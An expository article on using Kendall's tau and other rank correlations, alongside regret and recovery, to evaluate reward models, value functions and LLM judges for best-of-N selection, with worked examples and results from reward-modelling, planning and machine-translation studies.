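# Kendall's tau and rank correlation as tests of learned scores that pick the best candidate

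## Learned scores, picking the best candidate, and counting pairs

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings of the same items agree. It equals 1 when the orderings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and computing it requires only counting pairs. Statisticians have applied it to many kinds of rankings since 1938. Machine-learning researchers also use it to test critics, which are learned functions that score several candidates so that a person or a program can pick the one with the highest score. A candidate may be an answer to a question, a robot's movement or a plan. The test compares the order of the scores with the order of the candidates' true values, or how good they really are.

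### Critics and the pools they score

One common critic is the reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people will like an answer. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, and they mostly use it to train chatbots. They can also use it after the chatbot is trained. The chatbot's language model writes several answers to one question, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the top-scoring answer.

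In robotics the critic is often a value function, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring from the current state. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, studied critics for actions in simulated mazes. For a given state and goal, a generator proposed 64 actions, and every critic scored the same 64. An action was good if it led to the goal soon. Singh ran the chosen actions in the simulator and scored each run as 0.99 raised to the number of steps it took to reach the goal, or zero if it did not reach the goal within 300 steps.

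A general-purpose language model can also act as a critic, without special training, if instructed to grade. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100. The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different chatbots' answers, and the main analysis used four answers to each prompt.

Each of these set-ups has a query, which is the one decision to make (a prompt, or a state together with a goal), and a pool, which is the N candidates for that decision. Argmax selection, also known as best-of-N, takes the candidate with the highest score. It helps when the candidates differ in quality and the critic's scores reflect the difference. Landesberg points out that it helps much less when the candidates are nearly identical, or when the user cannot wait for more than one. Argmax selection does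 not change the generator. Training a generator to get higher scores from the critic is a different use, because the candidates change during training, and Landesberg's measurements do not cover it.

A candidate's true value can't be observed directly, so a test needs a reference value to stand in for it. Reference values vary a good deal in quality. Singh built one problem simple enough to have a formula for the true value. A point moves on a plane, and the value of a move is minus the remaining distance to the goal. The mazes have no such formula, so Singh used the average estimate of three separately trained value networks. This average met the reliability criteria, fixed in advance, in only one of three mazes. Landesberg's reference values were scores between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset.

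### What a pick is worth

Suppose that a pool holds five answers, A to E, and that a critic, X, scores them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | True value | Score from critic X |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 7 |
| B | 0.80 | 6 |
| C | 0.70 | 8 |
| D | 0.40 | 3 |
| E | 0.20 | 1 |

Argmax selection takes C, although A is the best answer. The regret of a pick is the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus the true value of the candidate picked, here 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Regret compares only candidates in the same pool, so it separates the critic's contribution from the generator's. If the generator offers five poor answers, every possible pick has a lower value, but regret is still zero if the critic picks the best of them. Singh used regret because, when two critics score the same pool, any difference in regret comes from how they rank the candidates.

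A regret of 0.20 is hard to judge without knowing how much was at stake. The average true value in the pool is 0.60, which is also what a blind draw would yield on average, so a perfect pick gains 0.30 over chance. Normalised regret is regret divided by that gap:

normalised regret = (best − picked) / (best − pool average) = 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

Zero means a perfect pick and 1 means a pick as good as random. A critic that does worse than chance scores above 1. Picking E, for example, would give 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33. The ratio is undefined when all candidates have the same value, because the gap is then zero. Singh adds a billionth to the denominator, so any pick from such a pool counts as perfect.

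Recovery is the share of the possible gain over chance that the critic achieves:

recovery = (picked − pool average) / (best − pool average) = 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33

On a single pool, recovery is exactly one minus normalised regret. Over many pools, this holds only if both use the same kind of average, and the two studies average differently. Singh divides within each pool and then averages the ratios. Landesberg averages the true values over all pools and then divides once. Suppose we add a second pool to the one above. In the new pool, the best candidate beats the average by only 0.03, and the critic finds it. Singh's method gives a mean normalised regret of 0.33, or a recovery of 0.67. Landesberg's gives a recovery of (0.10 + 0.03) / (0.30 + 0.03), or 0.39, because the pool with the larger gap between best and average counts for more. Neither method is wrong, but a reader comparing figures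 from the two studies needs to convert them first.

Top-1 accuracy is a simpler measure, the share of pools in which the critic picks the truly best candidate. Critic X misses here, and the size of the miss does not matter. How much information this loses depends on the pool. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a critic gives all four the same score, its pick is random and has an expected value of about 0.74. Top-1 accuracy loses little information in that pool, because one candidate stands out and the other three are worth about the same. If the second candidate were worth 0.89, a critic that always chose it would have a top-1 accuracy of zero but almost no regret.

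### Counting pairs

All the measures so far concern the one candidate that the selection takes. Tau takes in the whole pool. Five candidates form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. A pair is concordant if the candidate with the higher true value also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. Critic X gets A and B in the right order (7 against 6), and likewise every pair that involves D or E. The exceptions are A with C and B with C, since C has the highest score and only the third-highest value. That makes eight concordant pairs and two discordant ones. Without ties, the formula is

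tau = (concordant − discordant) / (N(N − 1)/2) = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60

The result has a direct reading in terms of chance. Draw two candidates at random from the pool: tau is the probability that they form a concordant pair minus the probability that they form a discordant one, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* explains. Without ties these two probabilities add up to 1. If p is the share of pairs in the right order, then tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and therefore

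p = (1 + tau) / 2

For critic X this gives 1.60 / 2 = 0.80, which matches the eight pairs out of ten. This conversion is useful whenever a paper reports tau, because people used to percentages misread the scale. A tau of 0.20 means that 60% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for coin flips, and a tau of 0.90 means that 95% are.

Tau also measures how many swaps of neighbouring candidates it would take to correct the critic's order. X's scores put the candidates in the order C, A, B, D, E, and swapping C with A and then with B gives the true order. Each swap of neighbours changes the order of exactly one pair, so the smallest number of swaps that turns one order into the other equals the number of discordant pairs. Computer scientists call this number the Kendall tau distance, or the bubble-sort distance, after a sorting method that works by swapping neighbours. With five candidates,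 the distance ranges from 0 to 10, and tau equals 1 minus twice the distance divided by 10.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Gustav Fechner and others first discussed Kendall's tau about 1900, and Maurice Kendall rediscovered it independently in 1938. But Fechner, a German physicist who founded the experimental measurement of sensation, died in 1887. His measure, which he devised for time series, first appeared in print in 1897. Heidelberger's *Fechner, Gustav Theodor* describes the *Kollektivmasslehre*, Fechner's posthumous book of that year, which Gottlob Friedrich Lipps edited.

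Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, recommended the coefficient as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. He also worked out how often each value arises by chance by comparing a given ranking with every possible ranking of the same objects. Five candidates have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them have two discordant pairs or fewer. Scores unrelated to quality would reach a tau of 0.60 or more in about 12% of pools of this size, so critic X's result on one pool is weak evidence that its scores track quality. In 1945 Kendall published a version for data with ties, where two candidates share a score or a value and the formula above is not enough.

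### Spearman's rho and Pearson's r

Papers that test critics often report a different correlation, most often Pearson's r, which uses the numbers themselves. For each candidate, the score's difference from the average score is multiplied by the true value's difference from the average true value. The sum of these products is then divided by the square root of (the sum of squared score differences × the sum of squared value differences). For critic X, the products add up to 3.1 and the divisor is 3.4, so r is 0.91. It reaches 1 only if the scores and the true values lie on a rising straight line.

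Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks in place of the numbers. Its name honours the psychologist Charles Spearman; Spearman (1904) wrote about correlation for "practical workers" and left the mathematical proofs out. Without ties there is a shortcut. Let d be the difference between a candidate's rank by score and its rank by true value; then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N(N² − 1))

Critic X ranks C two places too high and A and B each one place too low. The squared rank errors add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

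Tau is also a Pearson correlation. Each pair of candidates, taken in both orders, gets +1 if the first has the higher score and −1 if the second does. The true values give a second list of signs in the same way, and tau is Pearson's r between the two lists. So r uses the sizes of the numbers, rho uses only their ranks, and tau uses only which member of each pair is higher.

Another critic, Y, gives the same five scores to different candidates: 7 to A, 8 to B, 6 to C, 1 to D and 3 to E. Its two discordant pairs are A with B and D with E.

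| Measure | Critic X | Critic Y |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate picked | C | B |
| Regret | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Normalised regret | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Recovery | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Best candidate picked? | no | no |
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Pearson's r | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Tau is equal for both critics because each gets two pairs wrong and tau weights every pair equally. Rho is higher for Y because squaring the rank differences gives one long displacement more weight than several short ones, and Y ranks every candidate within one place of its correct position. Pearson's r is higher for X, even though X's pick is worse. E is by far the worst answer and X gives it by far the lowest score, so E alone contributes 1.6 of the 3.1 in the sum of products. Argmax selection would not pick E with either critic.

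A critic that ranked the candidates A, E, B, C, D would pick the best candidate, yet its rho and tau would both be 0.40, so the table does not show that rho is the statistic to trust.

Pearson's r is also sensitive to extreme scores. If critic X had scored C at 80 instead of 8, the order of the scores would stay the same, and so would the pick, tau and rho, but r would fall from 0.91 to 0.26. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes, any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves tau and rho unchanged. Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), in *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*, recount that statisticians in Kendall's time, the 1930s and 1940s, had come to distrust conventional tests on data with outliers and so turned to ranks, even though converting to ranks can lose information. With critics, the lost information is the size of the gaps. Tau gives the same weight to putting A above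 B, where the true values differ by 0.10, as to putting A above E, where they differ by 0.70.

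## Deciding whether only the order of the scores matters

Argmax selection, like tau, does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores, but some other uses of a critic do. A tester therefore needs to know how the scores will be used before choosing a statistic.

### Why the pick and tau depend only on order

Suppose we replace every score s in a pool with h(s), where h is a strictly increasing function. The difference between any two candidates' scores keeps its sign, and tied scores stay tied. Tau uses the scores only through these signs, so it doesn't change. The top score also stays with the same candidate, or the same tied candidates, so the pick doesn't change, and neither do regret, recovery and top-1 accuracy. The function can differ from pool to pool, because argmax selection never compares candidates from different pools.

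Pearson's r and squared error can change even when the order of the scores stays the same. Suppose two new critics, V and W, score the five answers from before. V's score is the true value raised to the tenth power, so its order is perfect but its scale is far from linear. W's scores equal the true values except for small errors on A and B.

| Candidate | True value | Score from V | Score from W |
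|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.107 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 0.20 |

V has a tau of 1 and picks A, with no regret. W has a tau of 0.80 and picks B, with a regret of 0.10. Yet r is 0.75 for V and 0.99 for W, and the mean squared error is 0.287 for V and 0.0014 for W. Anyone who chose between them by r or mean squared error would take W and get the worse candidate.

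The same thing happens on real data when scores are recalibrated, which means fitting a function to labelled examples so that the scores match the reference values better. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five language-model judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. Averaged over the judges, the correlation across all prompts and answers rose by about 23%, while recovery fell by about 0.3 percentage points. The fitted function can have flat stretches, which turn different scores into ties, so the picks can change slightly.

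Landesberg also added answer length as a second input. The correlation rose by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, but the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg argues that length broke ties without tracking quality. That can't fully explain the results, because a tie-break unrelated to quality would do no better on average than the random one it replaced. The share may have fallen partly because it now included pairs that used to tie, which are probably harder to order correctly.

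### Order consistency

To turn people's choices into scores, reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rate players from the results of their games. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 to 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that choosing good answers does not require accurate probabilities. The learned reward only has to be order-consistent. For any two prompt–answer pairs, with true rewards r₁ and r₂ and learned rewards q₁ and q₂, this means

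(q₁ − q₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

A learned reward that meets this condition is a strictly increasing function of the true one, so the proof above applies to it.

The true order is unknown, and people's choices are noisy. Sun and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and they derive a lower bound on how often a model that agrees with people's choices also agrees with the true order. The bound is loose. If the model matches 99.75% of the choices, and the choices are at least 97% reliable on nine pairs out of ten, the bound guarantees the right order for only 65% of pairs.

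If only the order of the scores matters, a simpler model than Bradley–Terry should work. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict, from an answer alone, whether it would win its comparison, and used the classifier's output as the reward. They compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models by having each pick the best of 500 answers. An existing reward model both labelled the training data and scored the picks. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Good picks therefore do not depend on the Bradley–Terry form. The experiment is weaker evidence that only order matters, because it compared only the picks, and the two kinds of model may have ordered the answers differently.

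Order consistency is also stricter than argmax selection requires, because it covers pairs of answers to different prompts. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would break order consistency without changing which answer is picked for any prompt.

### From tau to the pick

With two candidates, the average tau determines the chance of a correct pick. There is only one pair, and the critic picks the better candidate exactly when that pair is concordant. The share of correct picks is therefore the share of correctly ordered pairs, and the earlier conversion from tau gives

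chance of picking the better of two = (1 + tau) / 2

This still holds if the critic sometimes gives both candidates the same score, as long as tied pairs count as zero in tau and the pick between them is made by coin flip. The formula also applies to two candidates drawn at random from a larger pool.

With more candidates, the link is much weaker. A tau of 1 still guarantees zero regret, because no candidate can outscore the best one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result for best-of-N, that no reward model can yield better picks on average than one that orders every pair correctly.

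The converse fails badly. Suppose that a critic puts the best candidate first and all the others in reverse order. The N − 1 pairs that include the best candidate are concordant, and the other (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 pairs are discordant. Dividing the difference by the total of N(N − 1)/2 pairs gives

tau = (2 − (N − 2)) / N = 4/N − 1

For N = 10 that is 9 concordant pairs, 36 discordant pairs and a tau of −0.6, with a perfect pick. A real critic is unlikely to behave like this, but a milder version is easy to imagine. A critic might recognise an excellent answer and be unable to tell the rest apart. If it ordered the rest at random, its average tau would be 2/N, or 0.2 for N = 10, and it would still never make a bad pick. A low tau is therefore not enough to reject a critic for argmax selection. (A high tau can also go with bad picks, for reasons that need a section of their own.)

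### Uses in which the gaps matter

An acceptance threshold is the simplest case. A developer might show an answer only if it scores above 0.5 and otherwise pass the question to a person. With critic V's scores, the developer would withhold all five answers, including A, whose quality is 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would let A, B and C through. But one threshold works for every query only if a given score means about the same quality across queries, and computing tau within each pool doesn't test that.

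A threshold can also apply to the margin between the top two scores. Landesberg sent prompts with small margins for reference labels, so that the best answer could replace the judge's pick. In this test, the margin was almost useless for finding the prompts where labels would help. With a quarter of the prompts labeled, the chosen answers had an average value of 0.796, compared with 0.795 when the prompts were picked at random and 0.834 with the best possible choice of prompts.

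The gaps between scores matter again when a system subtracts a cost from the score. Suppose answer A costs 0.20 to use and the others are free. B is now the best choice, at 0.80 against 0.70 for A. Critic V ranks the answers in perfect order but still chooses A, because its score for A minus the cost is 0.349 − 0.20 = 0.149, which is more than its score of 0.107 for B. Critic W chooses B.

In automated planning, a planner searches for a sequence of steps to a goal, and a heuristic estimates how far each state is from that goal. Greedy best-first search always explores the state with the lowest estimate next. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (2022) proves that two heuristics that put states in the same order lead to identical greedy searches. For this reason, *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016) optimises tau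 in training. It computes tau within each problem because a search never compares states from different problems.

A* search ranks paths by the cost so far plus the heuristic, and a weighted version first multiplies the heuristic by a number w. As *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) explains, ignoring the heuristic gives Dijkstra's algorithm, which goes by path cost alone, and letting w grow without limit gives greedy search. Changing a positive w can therefore change the search even though the order of the heuristic's estimates stays the same. In the experiments of *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023), a heuristic trained for greedy search could do poorly in A*, while heuristics trained with a ranking objective designed for A* did best there in all but one case. Order is still a good target, but it has to be the order of the total.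 When a cost is subtracted from a critic's score, this means computing tau and regret on score minus cost.

Some systems sample a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score), instead of taking the top one. A similar formula appears in the theory of training chatbots with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), the softmax policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of a scaled reward. Critic X's scores of 7, 6, 8, 3 and 1 would give C a 66% chance, A 24% and B 9%, for an average true value of 0.76. If every score is divided by 10, C's chance falls to 26%, E's rises to 13% and the average value drops to 0.66. Tau and Pearson's r are the same in both cases, so a test for this use has to compare the sizes of the gaps between scores with the sizes the sampler needs.

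The last of these uses compares scores across queries, for example to find the questions that a chatbot answers worst. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are a poor basis for this use, because they don't directly determine how high a prompt's rewards are overall. In a Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt leaves the differences between its answers unchanged. Sun and colleagues also trained on comparisons between answers to different prompts, which improved the best-of-500 picks, mostly where two answers to the same prompt tended to be alike.

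### Training a generator on the scores

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the generator. It samples outputs and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In the simplest model, the generator has one adjustable number for each possible output, and the slope of the average reward with respect to that number is

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose there are two outputs, each with probability 0.5. The slope for the better output is 0.25 when the rewards are 1 and 0, and 0.005 when they are 0.51 and 0.49. Both pairs of rewards rank the outputs in the same order, but the first training step is fifty times smaller with the second pair.

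Razin and colleagues generalize this result in terms of reward variance, which is measured over the outputs that the generator currently produces. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly ordered reward can be arbitrarily slow if the reward is nearly equal for all the outputs that the generator is likely to produce. Training with an almost completely misordered reward can be fast by comparison if the reward puts one good output far above everything else. When that output is the best one and the rest are in reverse order, this is the ordering with a tau of 4/N − 1. The comparison assumes exact slopes and the simple one-number-per-output generator, so Razin and colleagues also tested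 it on real language models.

In the main experiment they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five learned reward models ordered between 59% and 66% of pairs of the generator's own outputs correctly, which corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.17 to 0.32. Their reward variances, on a common scale, ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's order but had much smaller gaps between scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26.

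After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own outputs. The negative figure shouldn't be taken as a general rule, since it comes from a handful of rewards that included the artificial sixth one. An average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. Order matters more as training goes on. With the learned models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the generator exploited their errors.

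Multiplying every reward by a constant c multiplies the variance by c², but it also magnifies the noise in the slopes, which in practice are estimated from a limited number of sampled outputs. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling did not change the pattern. Variance also depends on the generator. When they trained several language models with four public reward models, which reward model worked best depended on the language model.

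### Which statistic for which use

The statistic should apply to whatever quantity the system acts on, over the candidates that it will compare.

| Use of the scores | What has to be right | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two | Order within the pair | Tau; (1 + tau)/2 is the success rate |
| Pick the top one of many | Order within the pool, mainly at the top | Tau within each pool as a diagnostic, regret or recovery as the test |
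| Accept above a threshold | Order across queries, and the meaning of the cut-off score | Error rates at the threshold |
| Subtract a cost | Gaps, in the same units as the cost | Tau and regret of score minus cost |
| Sample by exp(score) | Gaps within the pool | Squared error of the gaps, average true value of the samples |
| Compare queries | Order across queries | Tau or r over all candidates together |
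| Train a generator | Order and spread on its own outputs | Share of pairs in the right order, together with reward variance |

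## Choosing which candidates to compare

Argmax selection never compares candidates for different queries, but a test can easily do so. If a tester computes tau once over all the candidates for all the queries, the result is called pooled tau, and most of its pairs combine candidates for different queries. With M queries and N candidates for each, the share of pairs within a single query is (N − 1)/(NM − 1). For 5,000 prompts with four answers each, that is 30,000 of about 200 million pairs, or 0.015%.

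Within-pool tau leaves out the other pairs. The tester computes tau inside each pool and then averages over the pools.

### Knowing which queries are easy

Suppose that a critic scores three answers to an easy question and three answers to a hard one. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Answer | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | F | 0.90 | 7 |
| Easy | G | 0.80 | 8 |
| Easy | H | 0.70 | 9 |
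| Hard | J | 0.30 | 1 |
| Hard | K | 0.20 | 2 |
| Hard | L | 0.10 | 3 |

Within each question the scores reverse the true order, so tau is −1 in both pools and the critic picks the worst answer both times. But all nine pairs that combine an answer to the easy question with an answer to the hard one are concordant. Over all six answers, tau is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20, and Pearson's r is 0.86. Both are positive because the critic has learned which question is easy, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

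More questions make the problem worse. If the critic puts the questions in the right order of difficulty, and no two questions overlap in the quality of their answers, then every pair of answers to different questions is concordant. With M questions and N answers to each, a critic that reverses the order within every pool still gets a pooled tau of 1 − 2(N − 1)/(NM − 1). For 100 questions with three answers each, this is 0.99.

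Pooled tau can also be too low. If the critic had scored the easy answers 3, 2 and 1 and the hard ones 9, 8 and 7, it would pick the best answer to both questions, but its pooled tau would be −0.20. Pearson's r has the same weakness when computed over all candidates at once. Landesberg sketches a proof that any overall r between 0 and 1 is compatible with any level of recovery.

### Three groupings from machine translation

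Machine translation researchers have dealt with this problem for years when testing metrics, which are programs that score translations, against human ratings. The main comparison takes place at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where several systems translate the same source texts. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) defines three ways to group the translations before computing a correlation. Each grouping contains different pairs and so suits a different decision.

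| Grouping | How to compute it | Decision it matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | One correlation over all translations | Apply one quality cut-off to a mixed collection |
| By item | Correlation among the translations of each source text, averaged over texts | Pick the best translation of a text |
| By system | Correlation among the translations from each system, averaged over systems | Find one system's weakest translations, for example to have an editor check them |

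Grouping by item gives within-pool tau. (Choosing the best system is a different problem, for which WMT first averages each system's scores.)

In WMT's early years, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence. This produced only pairs of translations that shared a source sentence, so the choice of grouping hardly arose. Later annotators scored each translation separately, which made it possible to compare any two. WMT used no grouping in 2021, all three groupings in 2022 and no grouping again in 2023. The organisers argued in 2021 that the other groupings gave only a partial view.

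To test the groupings, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict human ratings of translations from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it cannot pick the best one. On the Chinese-to-English data from 2023, its tau was 0.397 with no grouping, higher than COMET (0.333) and BLEURT-20 (0.310), two established metrics that use the translation. Its tau was 0.411 when grouped by system and zero when grouped by item. The tau of another metric, eBLEU, changed sign, from −0.041 with no grouping to 0.156 by item.

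For some purposes, Perrella and colleagues are too harsh in calling the source-only scorer's learned patterns spurious. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that, of the learned estimators it tested, the same scorer was the best at estimating how hard a text is to translate. Such estimates could help someone decide which texts to give to a human translator.

Better metrics may depend on difficulty too. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the strongest metrics in 2023, had an ungrouped Pearson correlation of 0.750 with the source-only scorer and 0.650 with the human ratings. Part of the 0.750 probably comes from the two scorers' similar designs and shared training data, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge. XCOMET-Ensemble also did well when they grouped by item, so it must have learned more than difficulty.

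Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, found the same effect in the 2024 English-to-German data. The source-only scorer ranked 13th of 26 metrics by ungrouped Pearson correlation, at 0.262, but its correlation by item was zero. In a cleaner test, they drew a random number for each source text, added it to all the human ratings of that text's translations, and compared the results with the original ratings. This leaves every comparison between translations of the same text unchanged. Of the four statistics they tried, only the ungrouped correlation fell.

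A drawback of grouping by item is that each correlation is computed from only a few candidates. Dilanni and Deutsch give the example of a text whose translations are all perfect except for one with a trivial error. In a Pearson correlation for that text alone, that translation becomes an extreme outlier. They suggest taking the differences between translations of the same text and computing one Pearson correlation over the differences from all texts, so that texts with large differences count for more. Averaging tau over pools has a similar problem, since a pool of nearly equal candidates counts as much as one where a bad pick would be much worse than the best candidate.

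### A judge with an overall correlation of 0.47

Landesberg's test of GPT-5 as a judge of answers to 5,000 prompts is the most detailed study of grouping for best-of-N selection. Each prompt had four answers. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, a third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model.

Across all prompts and answers, the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference values. To measure agreement within prompts, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and from its reference values, then correlated the remainders. With pools of equal size, this gives the same number as Dilanni and Deutsch's correlation of differences. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, and the average within-prompt tau was 0.26, using tau-b, which corrects for ties in both lists. Recovery was 21.0%, with a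 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The overall correlation is so much higher because most of the variation is between prompts. Differences between prompt averages make up 81% of the variance in the reference values and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The overall correlation is the sum of two parts:

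overall r = (r between prompt averages) × √(0.81 × 0.74) + (r within prompts) × √(0.19 × 0.26)

The second part is 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06, which leaves 0.41 for the first. A judge that agreed equally well on prompt averages would still have an overall r of 0.41 if it could not distinguish between answers to the same prompt, and would reach only 0.63 if its within-prompt agreement were perfect.

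If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when most of the variation is within prompts. Landesberg checked this on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, using the correctness of each answer as the reference value. Only 30% of the variance was between problems, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. Recovery was 30%.

In a simple model, recovery equals the within-pool correlation, ρ. Suppose the true values in a pool are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is ρ times the true value plus independent normal noise, with the noise scaled so that the scores also have standard deviation 1. A candidate with score s then has an expected true value of ρs. The highest of N scores has the same expected value as the highest of N true values, because scores and true values have the same distribution. The expected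 true value of the pick is therefore ρ times that of the best candidate. A random pick has an expected true value of zero, so recovery is ρ.

By this rule the judge should have recovered 27% of the possible gain, but it recovered 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and to departures from the normal model. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so the pick was made at random from those answers.

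Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall r | Within-prompt r | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

In the table, the overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, which supports the claim that an overall correlation makes a judge look better than it is. But the overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. The table therefore doesn't show that choosing a judge by overall correlation leads to a bad choice, although the sentinel results from machine translation show that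 it can.

Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of around 0.4. This threshold comes from an estimated curve on which 50% recovery requires a correlation of 0.42 and 25% recovery requires 0.17. The main judge had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered less than 25%, so the curve is a rough guide at best.

### Asking for comparisons instead of scores

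The many ties may have hidden differences between answers that the judge could detect. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers by asking GPT-5 which answer in each pair was better. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference values differed. GPT-5 nearly always chose one answer when it compared these pairs directly, and 78.5% of its choices were right. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which raises the recovery figures somewhat.

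These pairs are pools of two, and the gain disappeared in a stricter test with pools of four. The judge compared every pair of answers in each pool, which took six comparisons per prompt instead of four separate scores. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that determine a language model's running cost.

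Neither result is enough to decide whether to use comparisons for best-of-4 selection. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% on those 40 prompts but only 21.0% on the 5,000, and Landesberg does not explain the difference. A developer would have to test comparisons on pools of four.

### What the main study leaves open

Landesberg took the dataset's reference values as given, without describing how they were produced. If they came from a language model similar to the judge, GPT-5.2, the judge's correlation of 0.87 would partly reflect preferences the two models share.

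These pools also mix two models and two sets of instructions, whereas best-of-N selection usually draws all its candidates from one model with the same instructions. A critic might do well on mixed pools by recognising the larger model's style, which would not help when every answer comes from the same model.

Landesberg ran a small pilot with four fresh answers from Llama-3.3-70B to each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference values. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main study, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. The judge found the best answer 27.4% of the time, barely better than picking at random. This test is the closest to real use, and its result is the worst for the judge. But it covered just 24 prompts, too few to distinguish a recovery of 2% from one of 20% with any confidence.

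### Easy candidates

Computing tau within pools does not help if the pools are too easy. Landesberg's dataset includes a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful, which the main analysis leaves out. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, the share of untied pairs the judge ordered correctly from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart, but the fifth answer added many pairs of a good answer and a bad one, and the judge ordered 98.2% of those correctly.

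The effect on tau is easy to calculate. Four candidates form six pairs, and a fifth adds four more. If the original four have a tau of t, and the critic correctly puts the new candidate last, then without ties

new tau = (6t + 4) / 10

A critic that ordered the original four candidates at random would now average a tau of 0.40 instead of zero, and one with a tau of 0.26 would rise to 0.56.

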